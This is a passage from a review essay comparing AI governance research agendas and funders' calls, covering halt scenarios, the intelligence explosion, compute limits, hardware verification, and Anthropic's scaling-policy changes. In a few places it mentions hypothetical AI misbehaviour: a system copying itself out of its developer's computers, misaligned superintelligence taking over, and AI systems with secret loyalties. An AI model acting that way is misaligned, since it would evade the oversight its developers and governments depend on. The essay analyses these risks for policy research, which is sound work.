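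| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
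| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to damage them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei have both described versions of the national project. Its aim is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no other country could challenge the United States. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail:

1. The United States loses its lead.
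2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. A frightened rival starts a war.
4. Progress runs into limits of hardware or software.
5. The AI systems turn out to be misaligned.
6. Superintelligence doesn't bring dominance, perhaps because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
7. Someone uses the project to seize power at home, or the government can't agree on how to use it.

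If each failure had a 10% chance and the failures were independent, the project would avoid all seven only 48% of the time. But the same arithmetic counts against any plan with many steps, including a halt, which would need international consent and a way to detect cheating, and would have to last for decades. A more specific argument against the project is that a race leaves little time to notice that its systems are misaligned, and a misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whether the United States or China built it.

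Barnett and Scher expect the Light-Touch scenario to be unstable, because governments are unlikely to leave companies alone once the companies' models can help design weapons. Until governments step in, companies would race each other, foreign states would steal model weights, and developers would release capable models that anyone could download. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology will keep up with these dangers, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, and threats of retaliation don't deter a suicidal terrorist.

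The sabotage scenario resembles a proposal that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state sees a rival approaching a dangerous capability, it attacks the rival's project, perhaps first with malware and eventually with bombs. Each side holds back because it expects the other to attack. Deterrence works only if states can detect a dangerous project and disrupt it before it succeeds. Projects would also need security that keeps terrorists out but lets rival governments in. Two states that trusted each other not to seek dominance could still build a misaligned system for profit.

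Barnett and Scher's ratings mostly cover a halt that succeeds, and the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately as a drawback. This limits their use for choosing between scenarios, because a government that tried for a halt and failed might end up in a race with less time to prepare. Barnett and Scher say in an appendix that they considered both how likely each scenario is and how much work on it could help, but they give no probabilities.

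The table also puts risks of very different severity side by side, since humanity can recover from many wars but not from extinction. A reader who cares only about loss of control would rank sabotage second, while one who mainly fears war would rank Light-Touch second.

### An Off Switch before a Halt

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there isn't enough political support for a halt, so they mainly ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. In its announcement of the agenda, MIRI says it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop if it decides to.

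An off switch for AI is controversial because whoever controls it could use it against a rival or a political opponent. Governments have the same worry about chips that need a foreign licence. Barnett and Scher propose a multilateral treaty with the same rules for everyone, and argue that this carries less risk of tyranny than control by one victorious country. Their argument is plausible, though they still rate the risk of lock-in under a halt as "mid".

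They expect a halt to have up to three stages. In an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers, governments would first contain the damage. They would then impose a pause of months to years and use that time to set up a moratorium that could last decades. They would lift the moratorium only once they had justified confidence that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

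The length of the American lead affects how much has to be ready before a pause. If American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, the United States could pause alone for up to nine months and use the time to negotiate. But if inspectors need equipment that takes two years to develop, work on it has to start at least 15 months before the pause. With no lead, both countries would have to pause at the same time.

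Here is a selection of the agenda's questions, in paraphrase:

| Scenario | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | If the US president wanted to halt AI development tomorrow, could they? What is the simplest version of an Off Switch that would work? How many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a real one? |
| US National Project | How can anyone measure the US lead? What safety research should be ready to hand to AI researchers as soon as they can do it? How would the project recognise that its strategy is too dangerous? |
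| Light-Touch | How can a government reduce racing between companies? How can a developer prove that the model it sells is the one that evaluators tested? |
| Threat of Sabotage | How long would a state need to build AI chips or a data centre in secret? Can sabotage keep working once each side has repaired its weaknesses? |

Answers to some questions would be useful in several scenarios. For example, knowing how much compute a dangerous model needs would help an inspector, a saboteur and a national project. Barnett and Scher mark about 40% of their projects as especially important, but a newcomer still has well over a hundred of these to choose from.

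Barnett and Scher ask how to concentrate AI development in the United States, since a government can more easily halt a few domestic projects than many foreign ones. This could work against their agenda's own goals, because other countries could reasonably see it as preparation for a national project and respond by racing or threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher warn that some of these measures could speed up AI development, but they give less attention to how China would interpret them.

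Another objection is that a ban lasting decades gives someone decades to cheat. Barnett and Scher's answer is to lengthen the "breakout time", the time a violator needs to succeed once it seriously starts trying. The most drastic way is to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. A violator would then have to rebuild an industry before training anything, which would be slow and hard to hide. This is probably the best available answer, but the countries that have to sign the treaty would give up far more.

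### The draft treaty and a limit that wears out

The treaty that MIRI later drafted sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 21 times that limit, according to Epoch AI estimates that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. A halt requires a limit that developers may not exceed, whereas the EU lets them exceed its threshold if they accept extra duties.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken such a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. After five years at that pace, a developer could get today's results from 10^24 FLOP with

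10^24 / 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

This is only about twice the compute used to train GPT-2, a barely coherent model from 2019. A single H100 at 40% utilization could perform that many operations in four months, and no satellite could find it.

Barnett and Scher ask how to discourage research on more efficient algorithms, through rules, funding or social norms. Limiting what computer scientists may study or publish is much more intrusive than limiting chips. They note that discouraging this research could get easier, because ideas may become harder to find and people without access to large computers may make less progress. One of their open questions is how much algorithmic research depends on large experiments, which matters as much for the intelligence explosion itself.

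### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. On that timeline, the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

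People and institutions don't speed up along with technology. In 2020 US regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after its maker announced trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, a month's delay would lose as much progress as a ten-month delay does now.

The case that something like this will happen starts from growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year, AI models of a fixed ability become about ten times cheaper to run and the compute available for running them grows 2.5 times, so developers can run 25 times as many copies. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Once AI systems contribute as much to research as people do, total research effort should grow very quickly.

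AI systems could also catch up with human researchers suddenly. If they did 1% as much research as humans and their contribution grew 25-fold a year, they would match human output in about 17 months. But this assumes that more copies of a model produce more research. A million copies of a model that can't design a good experiment may still be unable to design one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a note that there is "room for disagreement" about how research effort grows with the number of copies.

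They then work out how much extra effort a century in a decade would take, using a standard economic model:

rate of progress = a × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and a is a constant. The first exponent means doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by only 68%, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The second means each doubling of technology makes further progress about five times harder, because people find the easy ideas first.

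To progress ten times as fast, the world would need 21.5 times as much research effort straight away, since 21.5^0.75 ≈ 10. The effort would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up the pace:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

If research effort rises smoothly, without the initial jump, it needs to grow closer to 1,000-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000-fold because laboratories and equipment won't grow as fast as thinking does. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That amounts to ten-million-fold growth in a decade, a thousand times the requirement.

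Their summary gives the conservative figure as ten *billion*, which doesn't match their table. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because both numbers are far above 10,000.

The choice of model matters much more. In the equation above, extra research effort always helps a good deal, however much there already is. A note in the paper gives another equation, in which the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort over the decade then raises the rate to 13 times today's by the end, but the average is only about seven times today's, which would bring 70 years of progress instead of more than 300. If ideas get harder to find, the figure would be lower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case "no longer seems clear" under this equation.

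Dafoe's bottleneck formula gives an even more pessimistic answer, because it implies that extra thinking adds nothing if the scarcest input is laboratory time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also say that fields such as mathematics and computer science could supply a century's progress by themselves, even if medicine made none.

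That last reply slightly weakens the rest of the agenda. A century of progress in mathematics and software would probably bring formidable hackers and better AI, but not necessarily new bioweapons or lunar mining. If progress is very uneven, some challenges become urgent while others can wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a "software feedback loop", in which AI systems improve AI software without more chips. The gains may dwindle. If the first generation of AI researchers improves performance by 100%, the next by 50%, the next by 25%, and so on, performance would never reach five times its starting level. For progress to speed up, every doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. They put the chance of this at roughly even. Their main argument doesn't depend on the loop, so evidence against it would make a century of progress in a decade less likely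 but wouldn't rule it out.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The scale runs from immediate painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and cooperates perfectly. Nobody can measure 0.1% of that, so the definition mainly tells readers how large a problem they have in mind. Their list is:

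- **AI takeover**, which they treat briefly because others have written so much about it.
- **Highly destructive technologies**, such as engineered pathogens and much larger nuclear arsenals. They calculate that an insect-sized killer drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar.
- **Power-concentrating mechanisms**, such as automated armies and bureaucracies that never abandon a dictator.
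- **Value lock-in**, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change.
- **AI agents and digital minds**, including what rights an AI system should have if its welfare matters morally.
- **Space governance**, including who may claim resources beyond Earth.
- **New competitive pressures.**
- **Epistemic disruption**, as AI distorts or improves society's ability to work out what is true.
- **Abundance**, and whether people manage to share and enjoy it.
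- **Unknown unknowns.**

The first four largely overlap with the risks described by Dafoe and by Barnett and Scher. The less familiar entries follow from the premise of an intelligence explosion. A government has more reason to prioritize property rights in space if it expects factories to double their output every few years or even months than if it expects another century of ordinary progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this "industrial explosion" once robots can build more robots and factories with little human help.

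The list also reflects a disagreement with the outlook behind MIRI's agenda. MacAskill and Moorhouse think alignment isn't enough, because an aligned system could still obey a dictator. They reject the "all or nothing" view that humanity will either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and let AI solve its other problems. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as an example of someone who holds this view.

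Barnett and Scher agree that a dictator is a danger, since lock-in is one of their four risks. They would presumably reply that preventing extinction comes first. If extinction is the default outcome, work on digital rights is wasted unless somebody prevents it, and a moratorium would leave time for the other questions. This is convincing if alignment is as hard as they believe. But if the risk of takeover is 10%, somebody controls a superintelligence in most possible futures, and who that is becomes very important.

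### What later AI can't settle

Many of these problems look like good work for a superintelligent adviser. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some can wait for one. They give several reasons for starting on the others now:

- Some dangers may come first. A new weapon or an attempted coup could arrive before any AI adviser that people have reason to trust.
- Some opportunities close. Early decisions set precedents, institutions take years to build, and rivals are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead.
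- Decisions made now affect the help itself, including how soon it arrives, how good it is and who can use it.

Legal questions about the rights of digital minds are more urgent than the philosophical ones. Whether a computer program can suffer is a hard question that a better researcher might answer later. But if courts first treat AI systems purely as property and companies build large businesses on that rule, a correct answer ten years later may change very little. Early laws could at least include a date for review.

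Their suggestions for immediate work include building AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions, drafting early designs for institutions to handle digital rights and space, and reducing bureaucratic obstacles to using AI in government. They also want data centres and the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to keep access to frontier AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's agenda conflicts with MIRI's. Barnett and Scher want to prevent the spread of advanced capabilities and are interested in concentrating development so that governments can stop it, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse want to distribute development so that nobody can seize power. A treaty that covered data centres in many democracies might partly satisfy both agendas, but wide access to the models themselves would not. A funder who supports both may end up funding some projects that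 work against each other.

The announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents the paper as the high-level agenda for work that Forethought, the research organisation behind it, is likely to do. Forethought features the paper in *Our research* under the question "How should we navigate explosive AI progress?" The paper frames a field much as Dafoe's agenda did, but makes a stronger assumption about how fast AI will progress.

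### How the premise changes the questions

These two agendas add a test to Dafoe's importance, tractability and neglect: how soon each question needs an answer. An important question can be given low priority if somebody better placed will be able to answer it in time, and a dull one gets higher priority if its answer takes years to put into practice.

Barnett and Scher leave most of the planning for a moratorium to the people living under it, who would have more time, more political support and perhaps some trustworthy AI systems. They therefore concentrate on how to bring a moratorium about, through emergency plans, legal powers and ways to monitor compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse can't assume that anyone will have more time, so they postpone only the problems that an AI system could solve quickly enough for people to still act on the solutions.

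If the premise is wrong, this ordering can waste effort. Suppose a project on space property law is worth 10 units if an explosion comes and 1 if it doesn't, because in a slow world lawyers could do the work decades later. A project on auditing AI companies is worth 4 either way. With p as the probability of an explosion, the space project is better when

10p + 1 × (1 − p) > 4

which means when p is above one third. At even odds it wins by 5.5 to 4. At 10% it loses by 1.9 to 4. The numbers are invented, but a researcher who doesn't accept the premise has a good reason to ignore much of the list.

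Some of this work, such as securing model weights against theft and planning for AI emergencies, would be useful at almost any speed of AI progress. Barnett and Scher also argue that an Off Switch would help against terrorism and the spread of weapons, even if they are wrong about misalignment. The monitoring would help, but a system built to stop all frontier development for decades is much more than a government needs to catch terrorists.

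MIRI's agenda also depends less on a sudden explosion. It expects dangerous systems within years or decades, and expects AI to go from roughly human to superhuman ability in less than a decade. If progress is slower but alignment is still very hard, a halt is still worth preparing for, and there is more time to prepare. If alignment is easy, a long halt would mostly delay medicines and other benefits. Evidence about how hard alignment is therefore matters to MIRI's agenda at least as much as evidence about the speed of progress.

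An explosion could also come too soon for either agenda to help. A new international institution that takes ten years to negotiate would be no use if the explosion began in two years. Emergency plans and powers that officials already have would be more useful in that case, and Barnett and Scher's question about what a president could do tomorrow would be one of the best on their list.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

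In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a model's score of more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified as one sign that AI was catching up with experts. OpenAI has since audited the benchmark, and in light of that audit a high score is much weaker evidence about research ability.

Their forecast from METR's time horizons has held up better. They reported that the length of machine-learning tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and that a simple extrapolation would reach month-long tasks within three to six years. By METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours in 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take almost four more doublings. At the same pace, that would take 27 months and happen in 2028, near the early end of their range.

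Month-long tasks would be 35 months away at the low end of METR's confidence interval (5 hours) and 14 months away at the high end (40 hours). Fithian's reanalysis is another reason not to trust a specific date.

A longer horizon also doesn't show that research is getting faster. The share of OpenAI's own short research tasks that its agents completed doubled to 46% between March and October. But suppose a project takes 100 hours, agents do 46 of them instantly, and people still need the other 54. The project would be finished only

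100 / 54 ≈ 1.9

times as fast. To go ten times as fast, agents would have to take over 90 of the 100 hours, and people would have to check the results in the time that was left. The share of tasks isn't the same as the share of hours, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how AI could do a great deal of the research while the pace changed much less.

The remaining work may also be the hardest. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that benchmarks leave out choosing a research direction, coordinating with colleagues and waiting days for an experiment to finish. Models produced nothing useful on the METR task of designing new evaluations. That is only one example, but AI systems would have to be good at this kind of work before they could run a feedback loop by themselves.

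These results support the claim that AI systems are doing more of the work of AI research, and quickly enough to take both agendas seriously. They don't show that each generation speeds up the next by as much as the one before did, which a self-sustaining explosion requires. The most relevant figures also come from OpenAI, which assessed its own products using its own definition of success.

An auditor under the revised FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty. A company could truthfully report that AI agents did most of its research tasks without revealing whether it was improving its models any faster. The auditor would need a second measurement, such as how many months and how much compute the company takes to reach each new level of performance. If AI systems do more of the work every year and each new level takes fewer months with the same number of chips, the premise is probably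 right.

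## Funders' requests for proposals and strategists' question lists

An auditor who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research needs measurements that nobody has developed yet, and someone has to pay for that work. A problem list can leave open who will pay, but a funder that publishes a request for proposals has to decide which topics qualify, who may apply, how large a grant can be and how to compare applications. Researchers can learn a lot from these decisions about which work will get done.

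Some funders present their calls for proposals as research agendas. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, described its 2025 call, *Funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, as a statement of the field's top research priorities. After a reader's comment, Longview changed the title and introduction to show that the text might interest people who weren't seeking funding.

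### Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, launched its general call with *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024). The later version, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, covered six areas:

- **Technical AI governance**, such as evaluations, compute governance and security for model weights.
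- **Policy development**, which means working out government policies in enough detail that officials could debate and implement them.
- **Frontier company policy**, such as incident reporting, outside audits and "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach a certain capability.
- **International AI governance**, including cooperation between the main states.
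- **Law**, including liability and antitrust.
- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling**, such as how soon and how suddenly very powerful AI might arrive.

The funder excluded governance work unless it was likely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risk. It would almost certainly have rejected even a very good proposal to study a city's rule on facial recognition cameras.

First grants were usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants with smaller projects were supposed to try other funders first. Coefficient Giving also preferred research leaders who had a track record and worked at or closely with an established institution. These terms suit a think tank or university lab better than a student who wants to work on one good question from the survey by Reuel and colleagues.

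The first application form was meant to take an hour, and most applicants would hear back within a week. Those who got through then spent two to six hours on a full proposal, and a grant investigation followed.

Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing that year, but wanted more of its staff to look for critical gaps themselves. That may well be a better use of their time, but it makes the funder's priorities harder for outsiders to see, because the gaps staff find don't appear on a public list. Coefficient Giving didn't say in its closing notice how many applications it had funded or what they cost.

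### Paying for better tests

A narrower call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, closed in April 2025. The funder thought testing wasn't mature enough to support the decisions governments and companies wanted to base on it. It identified three gaps: benchmarks for dangerous capabilities were too easy or too narrow, the science of interpreting results was underdeveloped, and outside evaluators had too little access to models.

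Open Philanthropy required new benchmarks to be relevant to a global catastrophe, test AI agents, measure what they were meant to measure, be difficult, and follow good scientific practice. A difficult enough benchmark would probably need tasks that take leading human experts days or more. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, so that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could at best rule out a risk, by showing that a model failed at something easier than the real task.

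An earlier call on AI agents, launched in November 2023, funded benchmarks including LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, and Cybench, which tests hacking. Less than a year and a half after the launch, the British and American AI safety institutes had used both benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

But the tests became outdated almost as quickly. By the 2025 call, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. A funder that pays for a hard test may soon have to pay for another.

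### $4.1 million and $2–10 million for hardware

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* covered functions that report on or limit the use of AI chips. Longview wanted designs and prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, teams to attack both, conferences, and possibly a new organisation. The request was much more specific than most problem lists. For example, Longview wanted a prototype that could show a chip's location to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres, work with leading Nvidia chips and resist sophisticated attempts to fake the result.

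Longview also ranked its topics. Its priorities were chip location checks, licences that chips need to run at full speed, limits on how fast model weights can leave a computer, and sensors that monitor workloads. Tools that let a chip's owner prove which computations the chip ran were among the other ideas it would consider. Longview gave priority to mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. Location checks are closer to working on existing chips than these proof tools and would help the United States enforce its export controls, though a treaty inspector might rank the proof tools higher.

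The sums are small for the problems involved. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for FlexHEGs, the secure processors designed to sit next to AI chips. Longview Philanthropy expected to award another $2 million to $10 million through its 2025 call. It also considered an initial grant in the same range for an organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. A large grant to this organisation could have left little for anything else.

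If an engineer costs $300,000 a year including equipment, $2 million pays for about two engineers for three years, and $10 million pays for about eleven. Two engineers are very unlikely to build a secure processor that a hostile government can't defeat, but eleven might produce a good prototype.

Baker and colleagues select 11 challenges for their three technical layers of verification. If Longview awarded the full $10 million and funders divided this and the earlier $4.1 million equally among those challenges, each would get only about $1.3 million. They include funding in their list of challenges and name government institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as possible sources.

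Installation would cost far more than research. Even if Cankaya's system met its target of less than 1% of the cost of the computers it monitors, monitoring a billion dollars' worth of computers could cost nearly $10 million, which is about the most that Longview expected to award. Philanthropists can pay for prototypes and for people to break them, but chipmakers or governments would have to pay for equipment in real data centres.

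### A 2026 call on concentrated power

Funders' priorities can change quickly. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, covered the risk that AI lets a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. Typical grants would start at $100,000 to $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months.

Longview's 12 priority areas included autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, government use of AI, and AI systems with "secret loyalties" to one person or group. MacAskill and Moorhouse had named power-concentrating mechanisms as a grand challenge the year before. Longview might have chosen the topic without their influence, but researchers convinced by their agenda could now apply for funding.

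The aims of the two Longview calls conflict in places. Chip licences, for example, could help enforce a treaty but would also concentrate power in whoever issues them. Longview was aware of this, and gave strong priority to local or decentralised enforcement in the hardware call. In 2026 it also warned applicants that tools for checking a model's integrity could help a state control how developers train models. An applicant working on licensing would do well to address both calls' concerns in one design.

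### Anderljung and Carlier's ideas for junior researchers

Strategists have also written question lists without offering funding. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected suggestions from people at GovAI for junior researchers who didn't know what to work on. The projects ranged from a few months' work to a whole PhD. Anderljung and Carlier didn't claim that the ideas were the highest priorities, and each idea represented only the views of the person who wrote it. They offered help finding mentors and wanted to hear from people who planned to work independently, so that researchers didn't unknowingly duplicate each other's projects.

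Many of the ideas include a research method. Jeffrey Ding proposed studying how people and machines fail together by comparing the 1988 Vincennes disaster with other military accidents. The Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to the official investigation, the ship's combat system worked perfectly. But important information appeared only on smaller screens that the crew had to call up during a crisis. Ding also pointed to an archive of discussions among computer safety researchers.

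Anderljung also suggested studying whether strict Californian rules on AI would spread to other places, as the state's car emission standards had. This has become easier to study now that New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold as California. The match fits the prediction, but doesn't by itself show that either state copied California. A researcher would have to look at how the laws were drafted, and at whether companies follow California's rules in states that have none.

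The ideas did circulate. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence* offers students one of the list's questions, on whether governments should set up funds to pay for compute. In 2024 Anderljung and Moritz von Knebel compiled a successor, *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, with 78 questions on subjects such as market concentration, shareholder activism and the nationalisation of AI. But a question can appear on many lists without anyone answering it. Barnard and Robertson say in *AI governance and strategy* that they often drew on other people's lists.

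### What makes a question actionable

*Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022) lists 11 questions about alignment, strategy and how quickly AI might take off. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, chose them based on what people could do with the answers. He thought a lack of good research was holding back efforts to prepare for transformative AI, which is roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

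Karnofsky calls a question actionable if a well-argued best guess at the answer would change what important decision-makers do, such as where they send money and talented people. Such a question can still be extremely hard to answer, so it needn't be tractable in Dafoe's sense.

The answer to Karnofsky's first question, how difficult alignment will be, could change what funders support. If alignment is very hard, they could pay for a campaign to persuade companies and countries to cooperate. If it isn't, they could help speed up the companies or countries most likely to use AI wisely.

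Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campaign is worth 10 units if alignment is hard and 2 if it is easy. Helping a careful company is worth 8 if alignment is easy but −4 if it is hard, because the help speeds up a dangerous race. If the two cases are equally likely, the campaign is worth 6 on average and helping the company is worth 2, so the funder pays for the campaign. If researchers could first find out which case is true, the funder would get 10 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9. The answer is therefore worth 3 units to the funder. If the campaign were better in both cases, the answer would be worth nothing to the funder because it would not change the decision.

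Coefficient Giving used almost the same test for research applications. It suggested asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

### A lab that needs another year

One of Karnofsky's strategy questions is how a company or government should act when it is close to building transformative AI, and how that should affect what it does now. His example is a lab that is at least 95% sure it could build a "virtual scientist" in three months by scaling up one of its systems. The lab would need at least another year to be confident that the system was aligned, and it has little idea how close its rivals are. Dafoe described a very similar lab in 2018.

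Suppose the lab is deciding whether to spend a year on alignment before spending three months on scaling. The right decision depends on how far its nearest rival is from a similar system, which the lab doesn't know. The lab can wait without losing its lead if the rival is more than 15 months away, but if the rival is six months away and the lab waits, the rival will get there first, perhaps with less care.

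With a good answer, the lab could decide in advance which test results should make it stop, protect its models from theft before they become dangerous, and agree with rivals on what to disclose. A government could decide which official the lab should call and what powers that official needs. A funder could pay for the coordination mechanisms that turn out to be missing. Karnofsky knew of no plausible general proposal at the time.

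Anthropic gave a partial answer in September 2023, when it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the date is from Anthropic's account of the policy). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. In Karnofsky's scenario, the policy would have required the lab to stop until its safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals were doing.

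In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it said kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. The new version dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The earlier policy had failed on the hardest part of Karnofsky's question, what to do when a rival may be close.

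Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Karnofsky said in the comments on his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he had always expected such commitments to work by leading to government policy. His earlier writing also allowed for an "escape clause" that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the system was about to overtake it.

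One critic in the same discussion replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him as binding. This is a strong objection to how people presented the policy, but it doesn't settle what the lab should do about a rival six months away. Karnofsky also isn't a neutral judge of the new policy, because he works at Anthropic.

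A leading company changed its rules in response to one possible answer and then partly reversed the change, so the question was actionable. But it remains open. A better answer would probably need either a way to check rivals' progress or a government that can make all of them stop.

### Who works on the hardest questions

In 2022 Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on questions like his at organisations with more than one member. He thought many capable people wrongly ruled themselves out for lack of experience, so he suggested a series of low-commitment tests. Readers first try to imagine spending a day on one of the questions, then read enough to begin, then see whether they can do two hours of focused work in a day. If that goes well, they try to do about 60 hours over four weeks. He expected most people to stop before the last step.

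80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, recommended the list in *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*. But a grantmaker commented under Karnofsky's post that he had met many people who supported others' attempts at the work and few who had put in substantial effort themselves. One reader published a series on how interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help with alignment. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that good questions weren't enough without salaries, supervision or a clear first step.

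Funders can supply those things. Longview's 2026 call offered career funding, typically for about three months, to people who wanted to learn about the subject before committing to a project. That is roughly the support Karnofsky thought people would need after their first few weeks.

### Should funders set the questions?

Funders can act quickly and coordinate people in ways that the writer of a list can't. For its hardware call, Longview offered to pair applicants with collaborators and was in touch with the developers of an existing location prototype. It also required anyone attacking a new device to work closely with the people building it, two groups that might otherwise have taken years to find each other.

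The most serious objection is that a few people make most of the choices. Coefficient Giving could recommend applications to its main partner, Good Ventures, and to more than 20 other philanthropists. Suppose 20 donors each have a 20% chance of liking an unusual idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

If all 20 follow one adviser, it is 20%. Real donors are somewhere in between. Full-time staff may well judge technical proposals better than 20 busy philanthropists would, but even a good adviser can have blind spots, and an applicant rejected because of one has few other places to apply.

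AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) offered support for research on identifying and evaluating AI agents, and Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers security technologies. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. These calls are much more useful to engineers than, for example, to a lawyer who wants to study who should appoint AI auditors.

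Funders who share assumptions can also make the same mistake. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the announcement of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, gives if-then commitments as a prominent reason to improve testing. Less than a year after that call closed, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter guessed that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into evaluations and the commitments based on them. Others thought this overstated the shift, and nobody gave figures to support the estimate. The evaluations are still useful because the EU AI Act requires them whatever companies promise, but this was partly luck, and funders can't count on such a law.

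Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its general outlook would probably improve their chances, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff on important points. This expectation of disagreement is a reasonable reply to the charge of groupthink. However, because the funder excluded work on ordinary harms, applicants could disagree more easily about how to prevent a catastrophe than about whether to focus on one.

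Some topics also suit grants better than others. A team can build a location prototype in two years and show that it works, but nobody can promise to work out by the end of a grant how a lab should treat its rivals, and no grant can give a regulator the power to appoint auditors. Funders can partly correct for this by paying people to explore, as Longview did, and by considering good proposals outside their named topics, as both funders did. They could also publish, with the applicants' permission, which applications they rejected for lack of fit, so that other donors could see what the calls had left out.

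## How the agendas compare with one another and with technical alignment agendas

Few AI governance questions have an answer as easy to check as whether a prototype can report a chip's location. The table compares nine governance documents. They seldom specify what would settle a question, so the last column is mostly inferred from how the questions are worded.

| Document | Premise about AI progress | Main reader | Form of question | Ranked? | What would count as an answer |
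|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe (2018) | Radical change possible within ten years, but timing very uncertain | Scholars, policymakers and philanthropists focused on extreme risks | How will states, firms and publics behave? | No, but he gives criteria | A convincing explanation or forecast |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Transformative AI may be close enough to prepare for | People who might work on strategy full-time | What should a lab or government do if this happens? | Selected, not ranked | A best guess good enough to change a decision |
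| MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) | A century of progress in a decade is likely | Researchers planning for rapid change | Which decisions can't wait? | By urgency | An institution or law that is ready in time |
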